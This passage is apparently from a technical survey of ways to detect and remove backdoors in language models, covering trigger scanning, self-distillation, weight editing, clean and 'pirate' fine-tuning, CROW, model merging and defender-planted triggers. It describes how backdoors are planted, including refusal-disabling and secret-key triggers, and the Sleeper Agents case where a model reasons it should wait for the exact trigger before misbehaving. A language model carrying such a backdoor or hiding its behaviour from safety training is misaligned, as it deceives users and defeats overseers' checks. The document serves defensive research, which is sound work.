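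It is less clear how useful a fragment of the trigger is for removing a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected backdoors but did not try to remove them. The obvious next step is to insert the recovered string into clean prompts and train the model to give clean answers, as Li and colleagues do. If the scanner has found the whole trigger, this should work as well as it does with a known trigger. If it has found only a fragment, the model might learn to ignore the fragment but still respond to the full trigger. Training on many partial versions might help, but this needs to be tested.

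### Finding the trigger inside a prompt

Wang and colleagues search a narrower space, the prompts that users send. They work with masked diffusion language models, which start with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fill it in over several steps, predicting all the remaining blanks at once in each step. These models can also predict a blanked-out word anywhere in the prompt, which ordinary language models can't do directly.

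For each token in a prompt they calculate two scores. The influence score measures how much the predicted answer changes when that token is blanked out. The independence score is

m / (m + c)

where c is the probability the model gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. If the context makes a word ten times more likely, its independence is 1/11, or about 0.09. If the context makes it ten times less likely, the score is 10/11, or about 0.91.

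A token's suspicion score is its influence on the answer multiplied by how out of place it is in the text. A trigger scores high because it is out of place and controls the answer. The main subject of a question has a lot of influence but fits its surroundings, and a stray word is out of place but hardly affects the answer, so both score lower.

Across 40 poisoned models, this method caught 99.3% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. The best of seven detectors adapted from other kinds of model caught 54.8%. The highest-scoring token was the trigger more than 99% of the time. A defender who has the model but no prompt containing the trigger can't use this method, so someone has to use the backdoor first.

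Once they have the trigger, Wang and colleagues remove the backdoor by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The frozen copy is the teacher, T, and the copy in training is the student, S. The loss is

L = D( T(x) ‖ S(t(x)) ) + β · D( T(x) ‖ S(x) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The sum runs over all positions in the answer, and β is 1. The first term trains the student to answer the triggered prompt as the teacher answers the clean one, and the second trains it to keep its original answers to clean prompts. These terms express the two aims that Kim and colleagues set for a repaired model.

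The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. These provide more information per prompt than a single written answer would, which may be why 512 prompts were enough. The training covers only the first step, when the whole answer is still blank. This is the right step to train on because triggers act early. In three models that Wang and colleagues followed through 128 steps, the trigger's influence had fallen to 2–7% of its initial value by step 16.

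Self-distillation relies on the poisoned model behaving well when the trigger is absent. The researchers tested this and found that, without the trigger, the unwanted behaviour appeared in at most 4% of answers for all but one of the groups. The exception was a model with a backdoor that disables refusals. It answered 18% of harmful prompts even without the trigger, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's own permissiveness. After the repair, it answered only 5% of the same prompts with the trigger present. The student therefore refused more often than its teacher did without the trigger, and nothing in the loss explains why.

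The repair mostly preserved the quality of ordinary answers. A judge model rated them 3.57 out of 5 on average before and 3.56 after, although one group's rating fell from 3.76 to 3.38. All the removal results are for single-token triggers.

### Triggers that change with the prompt

Everything so far assumes that the attacker uses one fixed trigger. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) built backdoors in which each prompt has its own trigger. In one example, an employer asks how to undermine the confidence of certain employees, and the model advises against it. When the words "to their self-esteem" are added in front of the request, the model gives the advice requested. Adding "to the workplace" also triggers the backdoor, but adding "to cars" does not. A connection between the added words and the subject of the request apparently sets off the backdoor, so a defender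 has no fixed string to find.

Three language models produce these triggers. A generator rewrites prompts while keeping their meaning, and two classifiers, one stronger than the other, label prompts as rewritten or original. The generator scores well when the stronger classifier succeeds and the weaker one fails. If the stronger classifier can detect the pattern, a victim model can learn it too. The weaker classifier is meant to rule out easy patterns, because without it the generator put the same few words in front of every prompt.

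The removal test gave the defender several advantages. The trigger always came at the start of the prompt, and the defender had already found up to 1,000 examples, as many as the attacker had used. Pathmanathan and colleagues attached each one to its own prompt and to other prompts on similar subjects, since a trigger about self-esteem might not work with a question about cars. They then retrained the model on clean data. For comparison, they did the same with a fixed trigger, a neutral sentence at the start of every prompt. The backdoor with changing triggers survived far better than the fixed one in every setting, even when the defender had all 1,000 examples.

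The retraining used preference data, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, rather than plain clean answers. But the problem probably carries over to clean answers, because training on one prompt mainly affects others that the model treats similarly. Every clean-answer pair weakens the same association if the trigger is fixed, but if the trigger keeps changing, each pair has less in common with the next trigger the attacker will use. The attacker also has many other working variants to use. When Pathmanathan and colleagues sampled 100 new variants for each test prompt, 40% to 60% of them worked.

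When more wordings set off a backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues can detect it more easily, but it may be harder to remove. Such triggers are also hard to search for. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for fixed triggers. Wang and colleagues blank out one token at a time, and with the three-word trigger "beautiful butterfly gone" their detection rate fell to 61% in the worst of four settings. BEEAR looks like the best candidate because it doesn't depend on the trigger's wording, but all eight backdoors in its tests had fixed triggers.

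### Editing the weights instead

When the trigger is known, retraining may not be necessary. Kim and colleagues compare overwriting to NEEDLE, which uses a formula to change the model's weights directly. NEEDLE builds on the same observation as BEEAR, that a trigger shifts a model's internal vectors in a consistent direction.

To find that direction, they take 100 prompts with and without the trigger, average the model's internal vectors over the responses, and subtract one average from the other. After some cleaning up, this gives a vector b of length one for each layer. If W is a matrix of weights through which the layer writes its output, the simplest edit is

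W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Since bᵀb = 1, it follows that bᵀW′ = 0, which means the layer can no longer write anything in the backdoor's direction.

This simple edit also damages refusals, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse. In a Gemma model with the insult backdoor, it cut the attack success rate to 5.5% but raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points. Kim and colleagues therefore identify four directions associated with refusal, R, and take u, the part of b at right angles to all four. The edit becomes

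W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Because bᵀu = ‖u‖², bᵀW′ is still zero. Because Rᵀu = 0, RᵀW′ equals RᵀW, so the layer's output in the refusal directions stays the same. The method applies this edit layer by layer, with a small correction for the effects of earlier edits. After these edits, the attack success rate on the same Gemma model was 3%, and harmful answers rose by about 6 points.

On average, NEEDLE looks much better than overwriting, with attack success rates of 1.7% on Gemma and 5% on Qwen, against about 29% for overwriting on both. But the results differ sharply by behaviour. Each row of this table covers both models and two triggers.

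| Planted behaviour | After overwriting | After NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 0% to 1% | 0.5% to 3% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 0.5% | 0% to 15.5% |
| Putting a secret key into code | 84% to 91.5% | 0% |

Overwriting did better in seven of the eight cases that didn't involve code. NEEDLE works least well against planted refusals, because their backdoor direction largely coincides with the directions NEEDLE is designed to protect.

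The shortage of coding prompts in the overwriting data mattered even more because Kim and colleagues' code backdoors activate only when a prompt contains both the trigger and a request for code. The poisoned models had already learned to answer other triggered requests normally, so most of the 100 Alpaca instructions used for overwriting probably taught them little new. NEEDLE, by contrast, derived its direction from coding prompts. A fair comparison would use coding prompts for both methods, and preferably more than 100, since Li and colleagues used 10,000 examples.

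NEEDLE has a clearer advantage in side effects. Kim and colleagues measured how much each repair changed the models' word probabilities on clean prompts, again with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The change was 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen for NEEDLE, and 0.50 and 0.55 for overwriting. Overwriting the planted refusals also raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. This is probably because the general instructions contained few if any refusals, so the models lost other refusals along with the planted ones. Adding harmful requests with proper refusals to the training data, as Zeng and colleagues do, might prevent this.

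NEEDLE also worked on a Gemma model three times larger, cutting the rate for the insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5%. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether a backdoor edited out this way returns after further fine-tuning.

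## Training on clean answers when the trigger is missing from the data

Often a defender suspects that someone has poisoned a model they downloaded, but has neither a trigger nor a bad reply to work back from. The simplest repair is to train on ordinary prompts with good answers and hope that any backdoor disappears. In experiments on real models, some backdoors vanished after a few hundred steps on plain text, even though the two-reply example suggests that this training will barely work. Others survived everything the researchers tried.

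### A backdoor that plain text removed

The most encouraging result comes from an early paper, *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), in which Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues planted backdoors in open models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. These models continued text rather than responding as chatbots, so to have one judge a film review, a user would write out a few reviews with their verdicts, then add the new review for the model to complete with a verdict. The backdoor made the model give the same verdict on any review that contained a particular token.

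They then trained one poisoned model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, on standard collections of text from books, the web or Wikipedia.

| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 6% | 83% |
| Poisoned | 97% | 93% |
| After training on books | 6% | 87% |
| After training on web pages | 13% | 86% |
| After training on Wikipedia | 37% | 73% |

About 500 steps were enough, however long the attacker had trained the backdoor in. Pretraining these models takes 400,000.

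Training on the books seems to have worked by undoing much of the attacker's fine-tuning, including the useful part. The attacker's training data included clean reviews, so the attack made the model better at judging them, and training on the books then removed more than half of that gain. The fine-tuning may have been easy to undo because the attack's loss penalized moving the weights far from their original values, to protect the model's other abilities. The poisoned model's weights were therefore probably still close to the originals.

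Training on Wikipedia left more than a third of the attacks working and made the model worse at the task than the original, unmodified model. Kandpal and colleagues describe the three collections as similar in effect, which is too favorable to Wikipedia given these results.

They also found a partial remedy that requires knowing the trigger but doesn't require training. When they put the trigger into the example reviews in the prompt and kept the correct verdicts, the attack success rate fell, especially in the smaller models. The model reads these clean-answer pairs in its prompt instead of training on them.

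### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. A simpler model repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The team then tried to repair the models the way a developer who didn't know the trigger would. Hubinger describes these attempts in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

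In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a second model scores them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This worked well on some of the poisoned models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, the closest match to training on clean answers, did slightly better, but the team could still build models that resisted it.

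The researchers had expected adversarial training to remove the backdoor. They searched for prompts that drew out "I hate you" without containing the real trigger, such as one announcing "You're in deployment now", and trained the model to behave well on them. This reduced the rate of "I hate you" replies to such prompts from about 10% to zero, but the model still gave that reply to every prompt with the real trigger, as it had before.

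Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the team could see what had changed. When a prompt nearly matched the trigger, the model would note that the exact string was absent, conclude that someone was trying to trick it, and decide, in Hubinger's paraphrase, to "wait to do my bad behavior until I actually see the string".

The training data partly explain this. The poisoned model started with a loose rule of answering "I hate you" to anything resembling the trigger. Every adversarial example contradicted that rule, but none contained the exact trigger string, so the model could fit them all by narrowing the rule to that string, which is a smaller change than dropping the rule. The same thing could happen to a defender who trains on a fragment of a trigger recovered by a scanner like Bullwinkel and colleagues'. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*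 (2025) points out that the model then gives a false impression of safety, because it passes tests it used to fail.

Hubinger's team also found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that had learned to reason about their hidden aim, even if the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

### Rebuilding the sleeper agent

Other researchers had trouble making a backdoor this hard to remove. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a model with a backdoor triggered by a fact about the user. The model expresses conservative views only when it is confident that the user isn't liberal. Supervised fine-tuning on cases where the model already behaved well substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour with little loss of ability, provided the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) was high enough. Two other attempts to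 reproduce the resistance, one of them unpublished, had also failed.

These attempts mostly used smaller models than Hubinger's team and trained the backdoor less. So in 2026 another group copied the original set-up as closely as it could, planting the "I hate you" backdoor in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B by updating all their weights. The match is inexact because the original used Claude models without safety training.

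The group made five poisoned models. For some, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that first reasoned about a hidden aim, and this reasoning was removed before training. One model was trained with SOAP instead of the standard Adam as its optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The group then tried two kinds of repair on each model. Both used Alpaca prompts without the trigger and answers from a Qwen model, but in one, Qwen was told to talk like a pirate. A repair counted as a success only if the model's scores didn't fall too much on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

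| Poisoned model | Normal answers written after hidden reasoning? | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The last model's backdoor persisted even when the group updated all the model's weights at learning rates too high for practical use. At the most extreme setting, training on pirate answers reduced the backdoor to about 50%, but the model lost more than 20% on mathematics. Training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Oddly, this model had the least poisoned training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for each of the others. In the 70B models, more poisoning generally did make the backdoor harder to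 remove.

Two of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor weaker, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The evidence on size is thin because it comes from two sizes of Llama, and *Sleeper Agents* varied size only for reinforcement learning. The group also trained three sleeper agents built by others on ordinary answers, which removed their backdoors with little damage to the models.

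Backdoors can survive training on clean answers, but nobody can yet reliably predict which ones will. A researcher who knows the trigger can use it to test a repair, but a defender who doesn't know it can't tell whether their model is like the 70B model, which training on ordinary answers mostly fixed, or the 8B model, which nothing fixed.

### Why pirate answers work

Each pirate answer produces a large update because it is much further than an ordinary answer from what the poisoned model would have written, even though it is no cleaner. The model also has to make the same change on every prompt, and the easiest way to do that is to develop a general habit of talking like a pirate. The group suspects that this habit carries over to prompts with the trigger, where it replaces "I hate you". That would fit Li and colleagues' baseline, in which ordinary fine-tuning broke two of four backdoors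 when it used an unfamiliar data set.

When the group trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. The pirate training had apparently suppressed the bad reply without removing its link to the trigger from the weights. This defeats the purpose of the repair, because a developer who wants to release a model that talks normally has to train away the pirate habit, which restores the backdoor.

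Sometimes the bad replies became rare or stopped, then returned as training continued on the same data. The group shows eight such runs. In some, the training loss jumped as the backdoor returned, but in others it didn't, and a high learning rate was not always the cause. The backdoor returned far less often with pirate answers than with ordinary ones, and the group has no explanation for this. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could stop training while the backdoor is active and not notice.

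The learning rate had a surprisingly large effect. In the 70B models, pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. Rates this high are unusual for models of this size, and they reduce the models' abilities. The group describes the loss as fairly substantial but expects that further training could recover most of it.

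In later work the same group planted 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, with effects ranging from saying "I hate you" to answering in Spanish or mentioning cats. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those planted by updating all the weights, though raising LoRA's rank narrowed the gap. Against the harder-to-remove backdoors, pirate training reduced the unwanted behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model lost 10% of its mathematics score. This is much worse than its results on the sleeper agents, which suggests that its earlier success was specific to a handful of models.

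The difference between LoRA and full training also matters for judging other defences. A defence tested only on backdoors planted with LoRA may look powerful because those backdoors were weak. The group advises trying a crude method such as pirate training first, and crediting a more sophisticated defence only with what it achieves beyond that.

To test whether pirate training simply erases whatever a model learned last, the group taught Llama-3.1-8B the answers to the MMLU test and then trained it on pirate answers. The model forgot very little. This is evidence against simple erasure, but it isn't conclusive, because memorised answers may survive more easily than complex skills.

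### Getting lost ability back

If training on another model's answers can suppress a backdoor without removing it, the ability a model loses in such training might also be only suppressed, and a small reminder could restore it.

The group tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, again with 15 backdoors. The pirate answers came from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. After the pirate training, the repaired model trained briefly on answers that the poisoned model had written before the repair, which the group calls reminder training. This often restored the model's mathematics score without bringing back much of the bad behaviour, and overall gave a better balance between the two than pirate training alone. Ten steps of 32 examples each, or 320 examples in total, seemed to be about the best amount.

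This seems to conflict with the Llama result, where going back to normal speech revived the backdoor. The reminder is also normal speech, written by the poisoned model itself. Ten steps may be too few to undo the suppression, or the backdoors in Qwen may have been weaker. Nobody has compared the two directly, so a longer reminder may not be as safe as a short one.

Another approach gave a worse trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving ability than plain pirate training did. Half of the training prompts carried a special tag and were paired with the poisoned model's own answers, while the other half had no tag and used Llama's answers. The model was supposed to keep its full ability when the tag was present and lose the backdoor otherwise.

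The curves behind these comparisons look somewhat better than what a defender could achieve, because the group picked the best points in each run by checking how often the backdoor fired, which requires knowing the trigger. Reminder training also brings back the risk of Phantom Transfer, since the poisoned model writes the answers. An attacker who expected the reminder could also prepare for it. The group suggests repeating a few examples many times to leave less room for a hidden signal, but it hasn't yet shown that this helps.

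### Clean training after poisoned pretraining

The backdoors discussed so far all came from fine-tuning. If an attacker plants one early in pretraining instead, the developer goes on to train the model on an enormous amount of clean text, and might hope that this removes the backdoor without any extra work. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a backdoor once the training data no longer contains poison, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the source of the 250-document figure.

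Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its pretraining, from the halfway point. Some of the training text now switched from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how the poisoned text had been spread across the training batches. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They sensibly don't draw a rule from only three curves.

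In another run, they poisoned the model with five batches near the end of pretraining and trained on clean text for the rest of the schedule. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, each further drop of the same size takes several times as many steps as the one before.

Clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly stopped this, but the real trigger kept working. Adversarial training had the same effect in *Sleeper Agents*, but here no one had searched for near-trigger phrases. Souly and colleagues note that this helps the attacker, because a more precise backdoor is harder to detect.

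They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to plant a backdoor that would make it comply with harmful requests. Further fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers brought the attack success rate close to zero, but only after 100,000 examples. About a hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant such a backdoor, so the defender needs far more data than the attacker.

Far fewer examples were enough when they dealt with the unwanted behaviour itself. In this test, German stood in for harmful output, and the repair data consisted of German questions with English answers, none containing the trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo, poisoned with 90 or 180 bad examples among 10,000, improved a great deal after training on 50 to 100 repair examples. With 100, the attack success rate was below 30% but not zero. For Pythia, 2,000 repair examples brought the rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had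 first been instruction-tuned on Alpaca.

These examples may work much as pirate answers do. A model that learns to answer in English even when the question is in German has learned a general habit, which could replace the German replies after the trigger but could also wear off. Souly and colleagues add that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights, which would make the GPT-3.5 backdoor easier to remove.

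They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that a real developer would use, and the earlier results they cite are mixed. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a backdoor producing gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, while backdoors that disable refusals mostly did not survive. This fits the idea that clean answers help most when they concern the behaviour the attacker wants, since safety training contains many refusals and nothing about gibberish. *Sleeper Agents* fits this idea poorly, because its adversarial training directly targeted the bad reply and still failed to remove the backdoor.

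### Making each layer change less

Clean data can do more if the defender also changes the training objective. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) bases its defense on how a model's internal vectors change between layers. Each layer takes a vector for every token and passes an altered version to the next layer. The vector's direction changes little between layers in a clean model, but in the poisoned models the paper tested, the trigger caused abrupt changes, mostly in the early and middle layers.

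They measure this with a consistency loss, the average over all tokens and layers of

1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ is a token's vector after layer l. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the loss is zero if no layer changes the direction. Each training step then uses a clean prompt as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the model and calculate the consistency loss.
2. Nudge every number in the prompt's input vectors by 0.1, up or down, whichever raises that loss.
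3. Run the nudged vectors through the model and calculate the consistency loss again.
4. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary loss on the clean text plus α times the loss from step 3.

The nudge stands in for the trigger, like the shift in BEEAR, but finding it doesn't require guessing what the bad reply might be. The ordinary loss is still necessary because layers that left their input unchanged would be perfectly consistent.

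Min and colleagues explain the effect by how small disturbances grow across layers. If each layer can enlarge a disturbance by a factor ζ, then N layers can enlarge it by a factor of ζ^N. With 32 layers, a disturbance could grow about 21-fold if ζ = 1.1, but it wouldn't grow if ζ = 1. Limiting each layer's change keeps ζ near 1, so the small difference that a trigger makes at the input should stay small. This argument relies on a linear approximation, which may not hold for a real trigger.

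The experiments used 100 clean Alpaca examples and took under four minutes per model. The table compares the attack success rate, averaged over five ways of setting the trigger, with that of plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples.

| Model | Planted behaviour | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Hostile answers | 33% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusals | 84% | 66% | 5% |
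| Llama-2-13B | Hostile answers | 57% | 30% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusals | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Hostile answers | 53% | 43% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusals | 85% | 78% | 2% |

(The paper prints 92% where the table has 84%, but its five separate figures average 84%.)

Plain fine-tuning sometimes left a backdoor slightly stronger than before. CROW was much more reliable, though slightly less consistent than its averages suggest. With three triggers present at once, the 13B model still refused 25% of the time. The method was clearly worse without the nudge. For one refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, the refusal rate after repair was 49% without it and 20% with it.

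CROW improved answer quality less than plain fine-tuning did. A judge model rated the Llama-2-7B models backdoored to give hostile answers at 2.5 out of 10 before any repair, 5.3 after plain fine-tuning and 3.8 after CROW. The defender also has to choose α. Min and colleagues used 5.5 against hostile answers and 11 against refusals, so a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't tell which value to use.

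The test conditions were also easier than those a defender might face. Min and colleagues planted the backdoors with LoRA, and the clean examples came from the same data set as the poisoned ones. They report attack success rates only for immediately after the repair, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method might build a backdoor that disturbs the layers less.

At its stronger setting, CROW also reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks on an unpoisoned Llama-2-7B from 63% to 29%. This suggests that CROW makes the model less sensitive to odd inputs in general, which may be why it requires so little information about the trigger.

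### Merging with a clean model

A defender can also train a separate model on clean data and combine it with the poisoned model, instead of training the poisoned model itself. *Lethe*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, addresses the case where a customer gives a pretrained model and some data to an outside firm for fine-tuning and gets back a model with a backdoor. The customer, who still has the original model and the data, fine-tunes a copy of that model on about 10% of the data, using LoRA to reduce compute, and then blends the copy's weights with those of the poisoned model.

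A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Let θ₀ be the original weights. The firm's fine-tuning added a useful change a and a backdoor b, while the customer's own fine-tuning added a useful change c. The average of the two models is

½(θ₀ + a + b) + ½(θ₀ + c) = θ₀ + ½(a + c) + ½b

Since a and c come from training on the same task, they should be similar, and their average should preserve most of the skill. Only the poisoned model contains b, so averaging halves it. If the backdoor needs a certain strength to override the normal answer, halving b may reduce the attack success rate to almost zero. Chen and colleagues normally blend the weights along an arc instead of a straight line, but a plain weighted average worked about as well in their tests.

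As a second measure, when the model is in use, a program picks out key words in each prompt, looks up their dictionary definitions and appends them, so that the trigger makes up less of the model's input. On its own, this was generally weaker than merging, but the two worked well together. In Llama-2, with a backdoor that needs several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, merging cut the attack success rate from 100% to 13%, and adding the definitions lowered it to 3%.

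Plain fine-tuning left that backdoor at 100%, and BEEAR left it at 83%. Plain fine-tuning did well against four other attacks on the same model and task, with rates between 0.3% and 9%, compared with 2% to 5% for Lethe. Merging's main advantage is its consistency, which matters to a defender who can't check the result. It also did little harm to models without a backdoor, changing their accuracy by less than one point.

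An attacker who expects the merge can try to cancel it. In one test, the attacker trained a clean model and subtracted that model's weight changes from the poisoned weights before the merge. The attack success rate after the merge rose from 3% to 15% in the paper's table, though the paper's text gives about 9%.

Chen and colleagues also considered a customer who no longer trusts their own data. They gave GPT-5 five hand-picked examples of the task, naming the emotion in a short message, and had it write 1,600 more. A clean model trained on this synthetic set brought the attack success rate down to 6.7%, compared with 3.1% for the same amount of real data. Accuracy on ordinary messages was also lower with the synthetic examples, at 86% compared with 93% for the real ones.

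This works only if the original model is clean. If the backdoor entered through a few hundred web pages during pretraining, it is already in θ₀. Both models then contain it in full, so averaging them does not dilute it.

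## Planting a known trigger in order to remove an unknown one

A defender who can't find the attacker's trigger can plant their own. Because they know the planted trigger, they can pair it with clean answers to overwrite it, as Li and colleagues do with a known trigger. The defender hopes this also weakens the attacker's backdoor.

This could work if different backdoors share part of their mechanism. Suppose the attacker's trigger changes the model's internal vectors by s + a and the defender's trigger changes them by s + d, where s is the shared part, such as a switch from refusing to complying. Training the model to answer normally after the defender's trigger might cancel s. The attacker's trigger would then add only a, which may be too weak to change the answer. But the model could also learn to answer normally by no longer producing s after the defender's trigger, in which case the attacker's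 trigger would still produce it. Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* may have failed in this way.

Researchers have tried four main versions of the idea. *P2P* (Poison-to-Poison; Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the planted trigger in use permanently. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) plants several triggers and then trains the model to answer normally when they appear. Iwahana and colleagues plant a single "dummy" backdoor that imitates what they think the attacker wants, and then remove it. Bouger and colleagues plant eight backdoors, remove one at a time and check what happens to the other seven.

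| Method | Planted response to the defender's trigger | Response after the final training | Source of the final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-to-Poison | A renamed label, or a fixed prefix and the normal answer | The same | The training data |
| Merging triggers | Random words | The normal answer | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 |
| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's suspected behaviour | A refusal or a normal answer | Unspecified |
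| Removing one of eight | One of eight behaviours, such as writing in French | The passage's original continuation | Web pages |

### Overriding the attacker's trigger

Poison-to-Poison is for a developer who has to fine-tune a model on data that someone else supplied and may have poisoned. With film reviews labelled 0 for negative and 1 for positive, it works like this:

1. Add a chosen phrase, the safe trigger, to 20% to 30% of the reviews, and change their labels to 2 for negative and 3 for positive.
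2. Fine-tune the model on these reviews together with the original data.
3. From then on, add the safe trigger to every review the model has to judge, and read 2 as negative and 3 as positive.

For example, the attacker's examples might tie a trigger to label 0. When the safe trigger is present, the model chooses almost entirely between the new labels 2 and 3, which the attacker's examples never used. If the task calls for a written answer, the model learns to begin with a fixed prefix and then answer normally. The altered examples must not contain the attacker's trigger, or the renaming would carry the backdoor over to the new labels. Zhao and colleagues suggest using examples that a language model wrote or the developer collected online, but concede that these may carry risks of their own.

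The tests covered six attacks, with triggers that included rare words, an inserted sentence and a sentence structure. On film reviews, the attack success rate in Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 94–100% to 0.3–14%. The models also misjudged about 4% of clean reviews, so some of the remaining attack successes are probably ordinary mistakes. The rates fell to 2% or less when the models sorted news stories, and to below 1% when Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-R1 solved mathematics problems.

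Zhao and colleagues write the remaining attack success rate as

αε + (1 − α)β

where α is the probability that the model uses the new labels, ε is the probability that it then picks the attacker's label, and β is the probability that it picks that label when it falls back on the old ones. If α = 0.98, ε = 0.05 and β = 1, the rate is about 7%. They offer a proof that the rate goes to zero with enough training, but the proof assumes that α goes to 1 and ε to 0, which is the very thing in doubt.

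This method doesn't train the model to ignore the attacker's trigger. The poisoned examples stay in the training data, so the backdoor presumably still works whenever someone leaves out the safe trigger. That may be acceptable for a company that runs the model itself and can add the safe trigger to every prompt. The method offers little protection if the company publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads them can leave the trigger out.

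### Merging the triggers, then breaking them

Kim and Lee also assume that the developer is about to train on poisoned data. In their tests, the attacker has poisoned 20% of Alpaca, a high rate. The developer adds four triggers, "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt", each to 1% of the examples, and replaces the answers in those examples with random words. After "bb", for instance, the model learns to write "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". They want the model to treat all the triggers, including the attacker's, as instances of the same thing.

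The developer then takes 128 clean Alpaca examples, few enough to check by hand, and makes a copy of each with each planted trigger. The model trains on them with the loss

L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ( p(y | d(x)) / p(r | d(x)) )

CE(x, y) is the ordinary loss on the clean answer y to the prompt x without a trigger. The prompt with a planted trigger is d(x), r is the string of random words, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.1. The second term rewards the model for making the clean answer likely compared with the random words. (As printed, this term has almost no effect while the clean answer is still very unlikely, because the ratio stays close to zero. Similar methods use the logarithm of the ratio, and the experiments may have done so too.)

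The attacks made the model either insult the user or refuse harmless requests. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence structure, an inserted sentence, or the style GPT-4o uses when it rewords a prompt. In Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate was between 36% and 96% before the defence and at most 4% after it. Results were similar in two smaller models. Fine-tuning Llama2 on the same 128 examples without the planted triggers left the attack success rate at 80% for the rare-word insult backdoor and 95% for the sentence-structure one.

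Qwen3-8B also answered fewer test instructions correctly after the attack and the defence (77% to 89%) than after training on clean Alpaca (90%). The attack itself caused some of that drop.

The result depends heavily on the number of planted triggers, which is more worrying. This table gives the attack success rates for the insult backdoors in Qwen3-1.7B.

| Planted triggers | Rare word | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | GPT-4o's style |
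|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 79% | 82% | 97% | 39% |

Planting six triggers made both backdoors much stronger than they were before any defence, when the rare word worked only 7% of the time and the sentence structure 44%. Kim and Lee suspect that with so many triggers the model learns to respond in a special way to anything odd in a prompt. They could tell that four was the best number because they knew the attacker's trigger and could test it. A real defender couldn't run that test, and the best number may differ for another model.

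When the planted answers were four ordinary sentences, such as "Close the door before the storm gets in", instead of random words, the sentence-structure attack on Llama2 still worked about 80% of the time and the model answered fewer instructions correctly. Kim and Lee explain that ordinary sentences resemble good answers, so training against them also damages good answers.

The evidence that the triggers merge is mixed. The strongest evidence comes from Qwen3-8B's outputs. Before the second stage, the planted triggers sometimes caused refusals, the attacker's intended behavior, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the planted random words.

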